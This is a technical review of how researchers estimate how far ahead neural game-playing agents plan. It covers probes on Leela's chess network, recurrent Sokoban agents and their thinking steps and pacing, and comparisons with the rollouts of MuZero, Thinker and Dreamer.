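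Cruz found that head L12H12 contributed more in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, contributed more in other lines. Measuring the horizon through L12H12 alone would therefore give a longer horizon for mating attacks than for wins without checkmate.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show how much the choice of puzzles can affect probe accuracy. They applied the same filters and got 90% accuracy on 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. On 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer favours the solution but the final output doesn't, the best probe reached 79%. The untrained baseline was also lower on those puzzles, so part of the 11-point drop may be because their third ply is harder to guess in general.

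All these samples are far from ordinary play. In a comment under the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner says that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. This is only an informal observation, but it means that 92% shouldn't be read as the chance of decoding Leela's move after next in an arbitrary position. When several quiet moves are equally good, Leela may often not plan a particular continuation.

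### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

A commenter on the same post objected that Leela may have learned to recognise tactical patterns that span several moves, without working through the moves. In the knight puzzle, the network could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the black king is in the corner, its escape square is covered, and a rook can reach the h-file. It could also learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can return to h6 and block the check.

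Such a network's choice would still depend on whether the rook can use h4. Patching h4 would therefore make that choice worse, and a probe could learn to decode h4 from the network's activations. The commenter concluded that these experiments can't distinguish pattern recognition from look-ahead, because both require the same information. The two would differ in unfamiliar positions, where a general procedure for following moves should still work but a learned pattern might not.

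The commenter later tested Leela's network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with one winning first move. The network found that move in slightly more than half of them. It solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it had to calculate the whole line. In the mating problems it solved, it estimated its chance of winning at about 40%, whatever the length of the mate. If it had detected the checkmate, that estimate should have been close to 100%.

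Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often gets the first move right without calculating why it works. The original study used a weaker network to remove puzzles whose first moves are easy to guess. In the final version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions, measuring Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of the probability of its move, and found broadly the same effects. So on the selected puzzles, information about the third ply affects Leela's evaluation as well as its choice of move. The composed problems still show that finding the first move of a long mate is poor evidence of a long horizon.

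Jenner responded to the broader objection by arguing that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a spectrum. A network could recognise a single arrangement of pieces, the same arrangement anywhere on the board, or any checkmate that an opponent can block, with a general algorithm at the far end. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads as evidence of mechanisms that work across many positions. Cruz's finding that L12H12 responds to similar arrangements at different plies supports this, although Cruz says the results can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

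Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela does *look-ahead*, meaning that it represents future moves along one line and uses them. They deliberately don't claim that it does search. A network could look ahead along one promising line and, if that line fails, play a safe move without looking ahead along any other.

The decodable horizon is the same under both accounts, because a pattern that includes the third ply contains information about that ply. The accounts differ in how far the estimate generalises. If Leela relies on familiar patterns, a horizon of five plies in Lichess puzzles may shrink in positions unlike those in its training games.

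### Two competing lines

Cruz tested whether Leela represents more than one line by looking for puzzles with two competing first moves, A and B. Leela had to give each at least 30% probability. After either move, it had to give at least 70% to a single reply, and then at least 70% to a single third ply. Cruz excluded checkmates and required the two first moves and two third plies to land on four different squares. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

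Patching the landing square of first move B consistently made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. This is almost unavoidable, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 100%. If A and B both start at 45% and patching lowers B to 30%, A rises to about 57%, as long as all moves except B keep the same proportions relative to each other.

Patching the third plies is more informative. Patching the landing square of B's third ply often made Leela more likely to play A first, and patching that of A's third ply often made it more likely to play B first. The network therefore seems to represent both continuations at once and use each to support its own first move. L12H12 passed information from the third ply to the first within each line, but passed little between the lines.

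The evidence is weaker than one would expect from a set of 609 puzzles. Cruz split them by pattern, and the four groups with published patching results contain 36 to 111 puzzles each. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela also had a noticeable preference for one of the moves.

This puts Leela partway between look-ahead and search, since it represents two continuations and they affect which first move it chooses. But the experiment doesn't show that Leela estimates the outcome of each continuation and compares them. The two could develop separately and compete only when the network turns its scores into probabilities.

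If Leela is evenly split between two lines, a probe that must name one third ply will be wrong about half the time, even if both continuations are easy to decode. The probe designed by Jenner and colleagues could avoid this because it takes the first ply's landing square as an input. Researchers could enter each line's first landing square in turn and check whether the probe finds the right continuation. That would give a separate decodable horizon for each line.

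## How level difficulty and computation time change the estimate

A Sokoban agent's measured horizon depends on the level, much as Leela's depended on the type of chess position. It also depends on how long the agent has been computing when researchers read its activations, because a DRC agent builds up its plan over several steps.

### Short levels and hard levels

The length of a level limits the horizon a probe can measure. If the agent will finish in L steps and has already taken t of them, the most distant event a probe can predict is L − t steps away. The median solution in the unfiltered training set is 30 steps long. On a level of that length, a researcher who leaves out the first five steps can't find a horizon longer than 25 steps, even if the agent can plan 100 steps ahead.

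Harder levels tend to have longer solutions, which raises this ceiling. But they probably also make a probe less accurate at any given distance, because the agent is more likely to start with a route that doesn't work and replace it later. Bush and colleagues looked at mistakes in the plans they decoded and found that the agent almost always corrected them in later steps. Many of the mistakes looked like plans the agent had considered before its final one. They inspected examples, though, and didn't measure how much the agent's changes of plan lowered probe accuracy on hard levels.

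Neither Bush and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues plot accuracy by distance separately for unfiltered, medium and hard levels. The 50-step result comes from hard levels only. Taufeeque and colleagues drew similar curves for two other networks, but mainly used medium levels for those, so comparing the curves can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the network.

A cleaner comparison would match levels on solution length and vary the difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues have published optimal solutions for the Boxoban levels, so a researcher could pick levels from each of the three sets whose solutions take 40 to 45 steps. The researcher would train one probe on all three sets and plot a separate accuracy curve for each. Because every level would have events at the same distances, a shortage of distant events couldn't explain a lower curve for the hard levels, but a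 different layout of walls still could, so each set would need its own baseline curve.

The same data could show whether changes of plan cause the extra errors on hard levels. If the probe's later predictions correct most of these errors before the box moves, the agent probably had a plan and revised it.

The labels "medium" and "hard" are rough, and the easier sets contain some difficult levels. A better measure might be the number of thinking steps the agent needs to solve a level. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels this way and found that levels needing more steps had longer optimal solutions on average. A researcher who compared these groups without matching levels on solution length would therefore find more distant events in the difficult groups.

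The agent's thinking time had little relation to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. A* examines positions in order of how short a solution through each one could be, so a level with many wrong turns that look promising can take it a long time. A DRC agent extends several routes at once, so it may lose little time to extra wrong turns but need more time for a longer route. That would explain why its thinking time follows solution length more closely than it follows the number of positions A* examines. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude only that the agent and A* probably rely on different heuristics.

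### What thinking steps change

Six thinking steps at the start of an episode raised the share of medium levels that the agent solved by 4.7 percentage points. The breakdown behind this figure shows that thinking changed much more than the solve rate:

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of levels |
| --- | --- |
| Solved, but unsolved without them | 6.9% |
| Unsolved, but solved without them | 2.2% |
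| Solved both times, with a higher reward | 19.0% |
| Solved both times, with a lower reward | 5.3% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.2% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.5% |

The first four rows make up a third of the levels, and in all of these the agent must have behaved differently after thinking. A probe's labels come from the agent's behaviour, so a researcher who reads the activations after six thinking steps has to record what the agent does from then on. Labels from an ordinary episode on the same level would often describe a different plan.

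In the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, its usual mistake without them was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. This earned an immediate reward but could block a route that another box needed. The agent had presumably not yet worked out the later part of the plan when it made that push, even if a probe could have decoded a long plan from its activations ten steps later.

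More thinking steps don't always help the agent. Its solve rate fell slightly when Taufeeque and colleagues gave it more than 16. They show one level from another collection that the agent solves with up to 16 steps but fails with 32 or more, and another level that it solves only with 128.

The benefit of forced thinking steps also changes during training. Most of it appeared within the first 70 million environment steps. On hard levels it kept growing until about 200 million steps and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the agent learned by itself when to stop and think on medium levels. If so, forced thinking steps will add less to a well-trained agent's horizon on those levels.

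### The plan after each tick

Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation, and applied their single-square probes after each tick. The probes' macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both the agent's moves and the box pushes, in all three layers.

The labels record what the agent did after the 15 ticks, so the probe's score measures how closely the plan at each tick matches the agent's final decision. The score would also rise if the agent replaced a good plan with a bad one during those ticks, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the plan improved. The improvement in the solve rate makes a worsening plan an unlikely explanation for most of the rise. Researchers could rule it out more directly by comparing each tick's plan with a set of working solutions to the level.

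Taufeeque and colleagues found the same rise in F1 with their own agent. The total length of the chains of arrows starting at the boxes also grew, both over the thinking steps and from tick to tick within a single step.

Both groups averaged F1 over events at all distances, so the curves don't show how the horizon grows. F1 could rise because the probe predicts the next few pushes more accurately, even if it predicts distant ones no better. The growing chains are better evidence that the plan reaches further ahead, although a long chain can also be wrong.

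Bush and colleagues argue that the agent uses the extra ticks to search deeper, and they support this with an experiment on its behaviour. They built levels like the corridor ones described earlier, in which the agent fails if it pushes the near box straight onto its target and blocks the way in. The corridors were 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long, with 80 levels of each length. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed this many thinking steps:

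| Corridor length (squares) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking steps needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each extra thinking step let the agent handle corridors about four squares longer. The test used only four corridor lengths, so the true figure could be anywhere from two to six squares per step.

In the longest corridors, the plans decoded after the first three ticks had the agent pushing the near box onto the target. Over the following steps, its planned path grew backwards from the far box towards the entrance. When the path reached the entrance square, the agent changed its plan and pushed the near box out of the way.

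This experiment measures how far away a problem can be and still affect the agent's *first* move, which the 50-step result does not measure. In these corridors, that distance was only a few squares without thinking time and at least 14 squares with three thinking steps. The 50-step result comes from a different agent on different levels, and it excludes the first five steps.

### Walking in circles

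Agents also take extra computation time without being forced to. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is why their agent sometimes walks in circles, which they call *pacing*, even though it receives a small penalty at every step. Most of these cycles begin within the first five steps of an episode.

They compared the plans during cycles with plans from other episodes at the same time step:

| Hard levels | During cycles | Outside cycles |
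| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 for box directions at the start | 51% | 68% |
| Increase in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

So the agent starts pacing when its plan is unusually poor, and the plan then improves about 60% faster than usual. (Here the length of the plan is the number of squares on which the probe predicts a push.)

However, comparing plans at the same time step doesn't ensure that the levels are equally difficult. The agent may pace more often on levels that are difficult for it, where its plan would be worse whether it paced or not. The faster improvement might also come partly from the worse initial plan, since a plan with an F1 of 51% has more room to improve than one with an F1 of 68%.

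Other experiments give better evidence that the agent paces to gain time. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps. They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still at a lower penalty than moving. These agents stood still more often, but the total time they spent standing still or walking in circles stayed about the same.

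In the pacing data, F1 on medium levels rose by 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 outside them. Both rates were lower on hard levels, where the plan improved about 30% more slowly. Measurements taken at the same step on medium and hard levels can therefore fall at different stages of planning, and some of the lower accuracy on hard levels may be due to unfinished plans.

Pacing affects both axes of an accuracy curve. If the agent walks in a circle for six steps, a push that would have been 30 steps after the activations at the start of the circle is now 36 steps after them, even though the plan is the same length. Those activations also contain an unusually poor plan, which lowers accuracy at these longer distances. Leaving cycles out of the step count removes the first effect. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode, which removes many of the states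 in which the agent is about to pace.

### How fast a plan can grow

The agent's plan takes time to form because the network extends each route a little at a time. The DRC updates its memory with *convolutions*, which calculate a new value for each square from the values at nearby squares, using the same small table of weights, called a *kernel*, everywhere on the board. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that extend a box's route, which they call *plan-extension kernels*.

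Suppose the network has marked a square "right", meaning that the agent will push a box right from there. A forward kernel extends a route from a box by also marking the next square "right", since the push will move the box there. Backward kernels extend a route from a target, so they put a "right" on the previous square, from which the box could have come. Other kernels let the route turn by activating a different direction on the next square. These have smaller weights, so the network tends to extend a route straight until the route meets an obstacle.

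Each of these kernels covers 3 × 3 squares, so information moves at most one square in any direction per convolution. Over n convolutions in a row, it can move up to n squares, so each square can depend on the (2n + 1) × (2n + 1) window around it. DRC(3,3) applies nine convolutions in a row per environment step, so information can move up to nine squares in any direction per step, which gives a 19 × 19 window.

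Nine convolutions are enough to cross an 8 × 8 board in one step, but the agent has to build a winding route square by square. At one square per convolution, a route can grow by at most nine squares per step from each end, so two ends growing towards each other can close a gap of at most 18 squares per step.

Three other parts of the network add to this reach:

- **The encoder** processes the image before the recurrent layers. It uses two 4 × 4 kernels, which combine with a layer's own 3 × 3 kernel into a single 9 × 9 kernel. A layer can therefore respond immediately to a box or target four squares away, and the network uses this to draw the first few squares of each route. Adding the eight remaining convolutions gives a maximum reach of 12 squares on the first step.
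- **Pooling** calculates the average and the maximum of each channel over the whole board and passes them to the next tick. This quickly tells every square that something is present somewhere, but a few summary numbers can't carry the shape of a route.
- **The carried-over state** lets the network continue from where it stopped on the previous step. After four steps it has applied 36 convolutions in a row, enough for a route much longer than any straight line on the board.

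The network relies heavily on the state it carries over from the previous step. Taufeeque and colleagues erased this state in the 59 channels that hold the plan and let the network recalculate them from the observation and the other channels. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 58%, compared with only 11% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

In practice, routes grow much more slowly than the limit. On a 20 × 20 level, they extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps, or roughly two squares per step at each end. This is close to the lower end of the range from the corridor experiment, although that experiment involved another agent and the route it would walk. Growth may be slower than the limit partly because the network also has to choose between routes and remove the ones that hit walls. In one level with two equally good routes, the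 network didn't settle on a direction for the box until the last tick of the second step.

Because routes grow from both ends, an early plan is often missing its middle. Suppose a box needs 20 pushes to reach its target, and the network has drawn five squares from each end. A probe would find the first five pushes and the last five, but miss the ten in between. In the first steps of an episode, accuracy may therefore fall with distance and then rise again. A horizon defined as the largest distance that passes the threshold would be misleadingly long. The stricter rule, which requires every shorter distance to pass too, would end the horizon at the gap.

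The time the network needs to complete a route also influences which plan the agent adopts. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one, because its last stretch arrived with a stronger signal. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, it chose the shorter one. Total length didn't decide the outcome in either case. A probe reading taken before the routes connect may therefore show a plan that the agent is about to abandon, even if that plan is already long.

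### Levels that are too large

Extra computation time can't extend a plan indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their first agent on *zig-zag* levels, where it has to push boxes from one side of the board to the other through a series of vertical lanes. It solved these levels up to a size of 15 × 15, with five lanes, but failed at 16 × 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. On the larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but couldn't find a way through the rest.

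This seems to happen because the signal for a route weakens as the route gets longer. On the 40 × 40 level, the signal faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues made it last longer by multiplying two groups of the network's recurrent weights, which include plan-extension kernels, by a constant. The network then solved the 40 × 40 level and zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25.

The main text of their paper gives the constant for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4. The appendix on the experiment gives 1.2 and shows that, with 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The constant that worked was therefore probably 1.2.

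A simplified calculation shows why such a small change could matter so much. Suppose each extension keeps 85% of the signal. After 12 squares, only 0.85^12, or 14%, is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor to 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, so the signal no longer fades. Multiplying them by 1.4 gives 1.19, so the signal grows at every square, including along routes that the network should have dropped. The real network limits the size of its activations, so the signal wouldn't grow forever, but wrong routes could still become too strong to erase.

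These results show that computation time determines how quickly a route grows, while the strength of the signal limits how long it can get. If a researcher gives an agent more thinking steps and its horizon stops increasing, the plan may be complete or the signal may have faded. Comparing levels of different lengths would help distinguish the two. A complete plan should end at the targets, while a plan cut short by a fading signal should stop after a similar number of squares on every long level.

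The agent can extend its plan as it moves, so solving a large level is not evidence of an equally long horizon. An agent that plans only one lane ahead might still get a box through five lanes. Results on the zig-zag levels show where the agent's planning fails but not how far ahead it plans, because no one has published probe curves for those levels.

### Networks with less computation or no memory

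Taufeeque and colleagues trained two other networks on the same levels as DRC(3,3). One, DRC(1,1), has one recurrent layer and runs one tick per step. The other is a ResNet, which has no memory and computes everything from the current observation.

| | DRC(3,3) | DRC(1,1) | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutions in a row per step, after the encoder | 9 | 1 | 27 |
| Memory between steps | yes | yes | no |
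| Box-direction F1 | 86.4% (hard levels) | 72.3% (medium levels) | 84.5% (medium levels) |
| Box moves predicted 50 steps ahead | at least 90% | fewer than in DRC(3,3) | about 80% |
| Medium levels solved | 76.6% | fewer than the ResNet | 59.4% |

DRC(1,1) has the shortest horizon. Its probe predicts the next few box moves well but does worse on distant ones. This fits its limited computation, since a route can grow by only one square per step after the encoder marks its start. DRC(1,1) also paces, and its plans still improve with thinking steps.

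But computation per step can't be the whole explanation. If it were, DRC(1,1) should catch up with enough time, since it applies as many convolutions in nine thinking steps as DRC(3,3) does in one. Yet the levels it solved only after more thinking were not longer than the others, whereas for DRC(3,3) they were. DRC(1,1) also has only 32 channels for storing plans, compared with 96 in DRC(3,3), which may limit how many distant pushes it can keep apart from the immediate ones.

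Two agents trained by Bush and colleagues allow a more even comparison because both apply nine layers per step. DRC(1,9) applies one layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) applies nine different layers once each. After equal training, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new unfiltered levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. On medium levels, five thinking steps raised the solve rate by 0.8 percentage points for DRC(1,9) and 5.3 for DRC(9,1). In the examples Bush and colleagues show, DRC(9,1) needed more environment steps to form its plan. It represents box pushes clearly in only three of its nine layers, so it may extend a route only about three times per step. The number of convolutions therefore sets an upper limit on how fast a plan can grow, but two networks with the same limit can plan at different speeds.

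The ResNet carries no plan over from earlier steps, but its 27 convolutions cover the whole board on every step. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict its box moves from the first steps of an episode about as well as from later ones. With a threshold of 80%, its horizon is about 50 steps, in the same range as DRC(3,3)'s, yet the ResNet solves far fewer medium levels. It evidently forms long plans too, but more of them fail. A long horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent is good at planning, because the horizon measures only whether the agent follows its plan, not whether the plan works.

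The F1 scores in the table also exaggerate how similar the two networks are, because the DRC(3,3) probe was applied to harder levels and the ResNet probe received 1,024 activations per square instead of 192. The ResNet probe's input was larger because the researchers joined the outputs of all the network's layers. When they probed the layers one at a time, the highest F1 was only 63.9%. A fair comparison would use the same levels for both networks and test how much the larger probe raises the F1.

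### When to read the activations

The right moment to read the activations depends on what the horizon is for. A researcher who wants to know what the agent had foreseen when it first moved should read them at the last tick of the first step, because the plan is less finished at earlier ticks and the agent chooses its action only after the last one. For an agent like DRC(3,3), this reading will probably give a horizon much shorter than 50 steps, and it may show the gap in the middle of the routes.

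A researcher who wants to know how far the agent *can* plan should let it think first. About six thinking steps seem reasonable for DRC(3,3), but adding more until the accuracy curve stops changing would be safer. The labels must then come from the episode that follows the thinking steps. Thinking first also gives every level the same computation time, whereas the agent's own pacing gives some levels more than others.

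The planning horizon is worth measuring separately just before pushes that the agent can't undo. The activations at the last tick before such a push show how much of the remaining solution the agent had worked out when it made the push. In levels that the agent solves only when given thinking steps, it otherwise makes such a push about four steps too early. An average over the whole episode would include many later states and hide the short horizon that caused the failure.

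Whenever researchers measure the horizon, they should also report how many ticks the agent had run. The 50-step figure for DRC(3,3), for example, was measured on an agent that had already run for at least 15 ticks. For a network without memory, like the ResNet, the number of earlier steps has little effect on the quality of the plan, but each step still leaves fewer future events to predict.

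## Checking the method on agents that plan with a model

Nobody knows how far ahead the Sokoban and chess networks plan, so there is no correct answer to compare a probe's estimate with. Agents that plan with an explicit model come closer to providing one. They generate future states before they act, and a researcher can record those states and count how many steps ahead they reach. If an agent rolls its model forward 10 steps and a probe finds a horizon of 3 or 40, either the probe is misleading or the agent also plans outside its rollouts.

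### How MuZero, Thinker and Dreamer use their models

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of a game instead of receiving the rules. An encoder turns the current observation into a *latent state*, a set of activations that stands for the situation. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and computes the next latent state and the reward. A third network estimates how good each state is and which actions are likely. Before each move, MuZero uses them to build a search tree:

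1. Starting from the current state, it follows promising actions until it reaches one it hasn't tried yet.
2. The dynamics network computes the state that this action leads to, and the third network estimates its value.
3. MuZero updates the average value of every action on the path.
4. After a fixed number of these simulations, it favours the first action that it tried most often.

The depth of the search tree depends on the number of simulations, which the designer sets. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) report in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* that in Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the tree was about 15 steps deep on average with 400 simulations and about 30 with more than 10,000.

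*Thinker* (2023) describes an agent that learns how to search. Before each real action, the agent takes K − 1 imaginary actions in its learned model. It can return to the current state to try another sequence of actions, and it has to return when a rollout would go deeper than L steps, because the model may be inaccurate that far ahead. A single rollout therefore can't be deeper than the smaller of L and K − 1 steps.

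Dreamer rolls out its model only during training, when its policy learns from imaginary episodes that the model generates. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this background planning. In Dreamer's third version, these episodes are 15 steps long and the discount horizon is 333 steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). When Dreamer acts, its policy chooses an action directly, so its rollout depth is zero. A probe might still find future actions in its activations, but there would be no rollout to compare them with. MuZero and Thinker are therefore better agents for calibration.

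### Predicting the next five actions

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, each for 25 million steps. They then trained separate networks to predict what each agent would do, using information from inside it:

| Agent | Type | Information given to the predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | Explicitly planning | The rollout it visited most, out of 100 simulations |
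| Thinker | Explicitly planning | All its rollouts and a summary of the search tree |
| DRC(3,3) | Implicitly planning | Its memory at every tick |
| IMPALA | Non-planning | The last layer of its convolutional network |

Chung and colleagues chose IMPALA, a model-free agent, as an example of an agent that doesn't plan. Their predictors were much more powerful than linear probes. Each had a convolutional encoder followed by a three-layer transformer, and learned from up to 50,000 steps of play. The predictors predicted the five actions after the current one, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. Baseline predictors received just the current board and action.

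For MuZero, access to the rollout raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. If the five predictions were independent, per-action accuracy would have risen from 83% to 97%. Thinker's gain was similar, while DRC and IMPALA improved only moderately.

These are time-indexed labels, the kind that Bush and colleagues could barely decode from their DRC agent. They work for MuZero because its rollout is already an ordered list of actions.

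The 87% is the accuracy one can expect when forecasting an agent whose plan is visible to the predictor. MuZero searches again at every step and may change its plan, so even a predictor that used the rollout perfectly would make some errors.

If IMPALA doesn't plan, its gain shows that a probe on an agent's activations can beat a probe on the raw board even when there is no plan to decode. Chung and colleagues point out that the activations may be easier to learn from than the raw board, and that their experiment can't distinguish this from a stored plan. One could require a planning agent's lead over the baseline to exceed IMPALA's, but IMPALA may plan too. The version they used is a convolutional network without memory, and Taufeeque and colleagues decoded long box routes from a ResNet of the same general kind.

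Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The rollouts of MuZero and Thinker greatly improved these predictions, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help. The colour doesn't affect the reward, so DRC and IMPALA probably ignore it, but the explicit planners' models had to reproduce the whole board, including the blue square. A probe can therefore give a short horizon for an agent that plans far ahead if the agent has no reason to represent the probed event.

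### Predicting by simulation

One can also predict an agent's behaviour without reading its activations. Chung and colleagues trained a model of Sokoban alongside DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent inside it for five steps, and gave the rollout to the predictor. This gave even better predictions than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The model was almost perfect and the agents always chose their highest-scoring action, so they behaved nearly the same in the simulation as in the real game.

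We can't learn an agent's planning horizon by simulating it, because simulation works just as well on an agent that never looks ahead. But for forecasting behaviour, simulation is a useful comparison to a horizon estimate, and it may be the better method when an accurate model is available.

When the model is poor, reading the plan is more reliable. Chung and colleagues tested this in three ways:

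- They made the model much smaller. It then predicted that a box could pass through a wall, and it lost the blue square.
- They replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with standing still. The model couldn't represent chance, so the player gradually faded from its predictions.
- They displayed the player up to one step away from its true position, and the player disappeared from the predictions altogether.

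Accuracy on the next five actions generally fell less for the explicit planners' rollouts than for the simulations of DRC and IMPALA. A rollout can be wrong about the world and still show what the agent intends to do, but a simulated agent may behave strangely on impossible boards. Neither method was consistently better for the blue square. These comparisons are less certain than the main results because they rest on one trained agent of each kind per setting.

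The study measured probe accuracy at a single distance into the future, so it gives only one point on each agent's accuracy curve. It can't show where MuZero's curve drops, or whether it drops near the end of the rollout.

### Decoding the states inside a rollout

Guei and colleagues examined MuZero's rollouts more directly. They trained a decoder to turn latent states into pictures of the game, and compared these with what really happened after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones for a few steps and were blurry by step 20, though they still followed the general course of the game. In three Atari video games, the errors grew faster, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. MuZero's training rollouts were only five steps long, and the Atari predictions got much worse beyond that.

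Their decoder differs from a probe in two ways. First, it was trained together with the agent, which encouraged MuZero's latent states to stay readable, though the agents played about as well as agents without a decoder. Second, the dynamics network received the actions the player actually took, so the decoder tested whether MuZero could predict the consequences of given actions, but not whether it had already chosen them.

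He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured errors in predicted reward instead of pictures. For a sequence of h actions, they added up the real discounted rewards and the rewards that the model predicts:

error = | Σ γ^k r_k − Σ γ^k u_k |, for k = 0 to h − 1

Here r_k is the real reward and u_k the predicted one. They tested MuZero on the game Breakout and two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily up to the longest they tested, 5 steps in Breakout and 10 in the control tasks. MuZero rolled out the same number of steps in training, so the model was already losing accuracy within the range it was trained on.

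The error was also larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. MuZero's search tends to follow likely actions, which keeps it where the model is most accurate. When He and colleagues stopped guiding the search toward likely actions and had it estimate values from random rollouts, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. A model that is accurate 10 steps ahead along the agent's usual path can therefore be wrong after three steps on an unusual one.

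Counting the steps in a search tree can also overstate how far ahead MuZero plans in the real game. Guei and colleagues found that in Gomoku, the tree often continues to place stones after someone has already won. Positions like these are more common near the end of a game and in larger trees. Researchers should exclude them when measuring rollout depth.

### The depth set, the accurate depth and the useful depth

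A probe's estimate could be compared with at least three rollout depths. The *set depth* is how far ahead the agent rolls out its model. The *accurate depth* is how far ahead the model's predictions still meet a chosen standard of accuracy. The *useful depth* is the one that gives the best decisions.

*HaM-World* (2026) measures how they differ for an agent that controls simulated bodies. At every step, the agent tries out many action sequences in its model, executes the first action of the plan it arrives at, and plans again. Its normal depth is six steps. The paper varies this depth without retraining the agent, and also measures the error of the model's predicted latent states:

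| Task | Error at 3 steps | Error at 20 steps | Best depth | Change in reward at depth 20, compared with depth 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | 0.77 | 7.30 | 12 | +5% |
| Cheetah | 1.21 | 9.45 | 14 | −9% |
| Reacher | 1.28 | 14.05 | 6 | −16% |
| Finger | 0.72 | 11.55 | 6 | −86% |

The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps, and planning 20 steps ahead hurt on three of the four tasks. The paper attributes this to errors that build up along the rollout. That is probably part of the reason, but the agent also tried the same number of sequences at every depth. There are many more possible 20-step sequences than 6-step ones, so its search became thinner as well as less accurate. The errors don't line up neatly with the losses either, since Reacher had the largest error at 20 steps and lost far less than Finger. (The scale of the errors may differ between tasks.)

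MuZero can also play worse with more search. Guei and colleagues found that thousands of simulations lowered its scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, while its play in Go and Gomoku kept improving. In Go, individual value estimates grew less accurate with depth, but averaging many of them cancelled out much of the error. Search can therefore remain useful beyond the depth at which single predictions are accurate.

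Search depth may matter less for acting than for learning. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) limited how deep MuZero searched during training. Searching only two steps deep worked surprisingly well, even in Go, and complex searches were clearly better only on the hardest reasoning tasks. They also found that search helps mainly by giving the agent better examples to learn from. A trained MuZero may therefore search 15 steps deep and still choose nearly the same action as it would have without searching.

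Newer work on Dreamer and similar agents finds the same gap between accuracy and success. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) started each model from a real situation, gave it a recorded sequence of actions, and compared the latent states it predicted with those it formed from the real observations. A score of 100% means perfect agreement. On CartPole, where the agent has to swing up a pole and balance it, DreamerV3 given exact positions and speeds scored 95% after 10 steps and 82% after 30. Given camera images instead, it scored 64% after 10 steps.

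TD-MPC2 and LeWM, two other agents that received a single image plus the true speeds, show the sharpest contrast. TD-MPC2 scored only 5% after 30 steps but earned a reward of 865, close to its 878 with exact information. LeWM scored 94% after 30 steps but earned 195. *HaM-World* gives TD-MPC2's official planning depth as three steps, after which it relies on a learned estimate of future reward, so it has little need for accuracy at step 30. LeWM learned without rewards and has to find the whole swing, which takes more than 30 steps, through its rollouts.

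Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used random actions for these tests. He and colleagues found that MuZero's model is less accurate for unlikely actions, so the low scores may understate how well the models predict the agents' own behaviour.

Probing only the present latent state would have missed these failures. In a controlled test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to an otherwise perfect model's predictions. The reward fell, even though probes could still decode the current state perfectly. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for four models on a block-pushing task. The models' probe scores differed by less than 0.03, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

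### Limits of the comparison

Even a perfect match between a probe's horizon and the rollout depth would only partly validate the method. The states inside a rollout are decodable because the agent computed them explicitly, one after another, so decoding the fifth state mostly tests the agent's model. Predicting an action five steps ahead from a single set of activations is harder, and a probe can succeed at it without the agent having planned. For example, if an agent always walks clockwise around obstacles, a probe can learn to predict its next five moves from its position alone, even if the agent considered none of them in advance.

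A probe on a rolled-out state may also recover an action only because the model received that action as input. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) addresses this problem in robots that predict the result of each candidate action. It separately probes the parts of the network that contain the action and the predicted future. The predicted future was more informative, with a correlation of 0.23 against 0.15 for the action, so the probe wasn't merely recovering the action.

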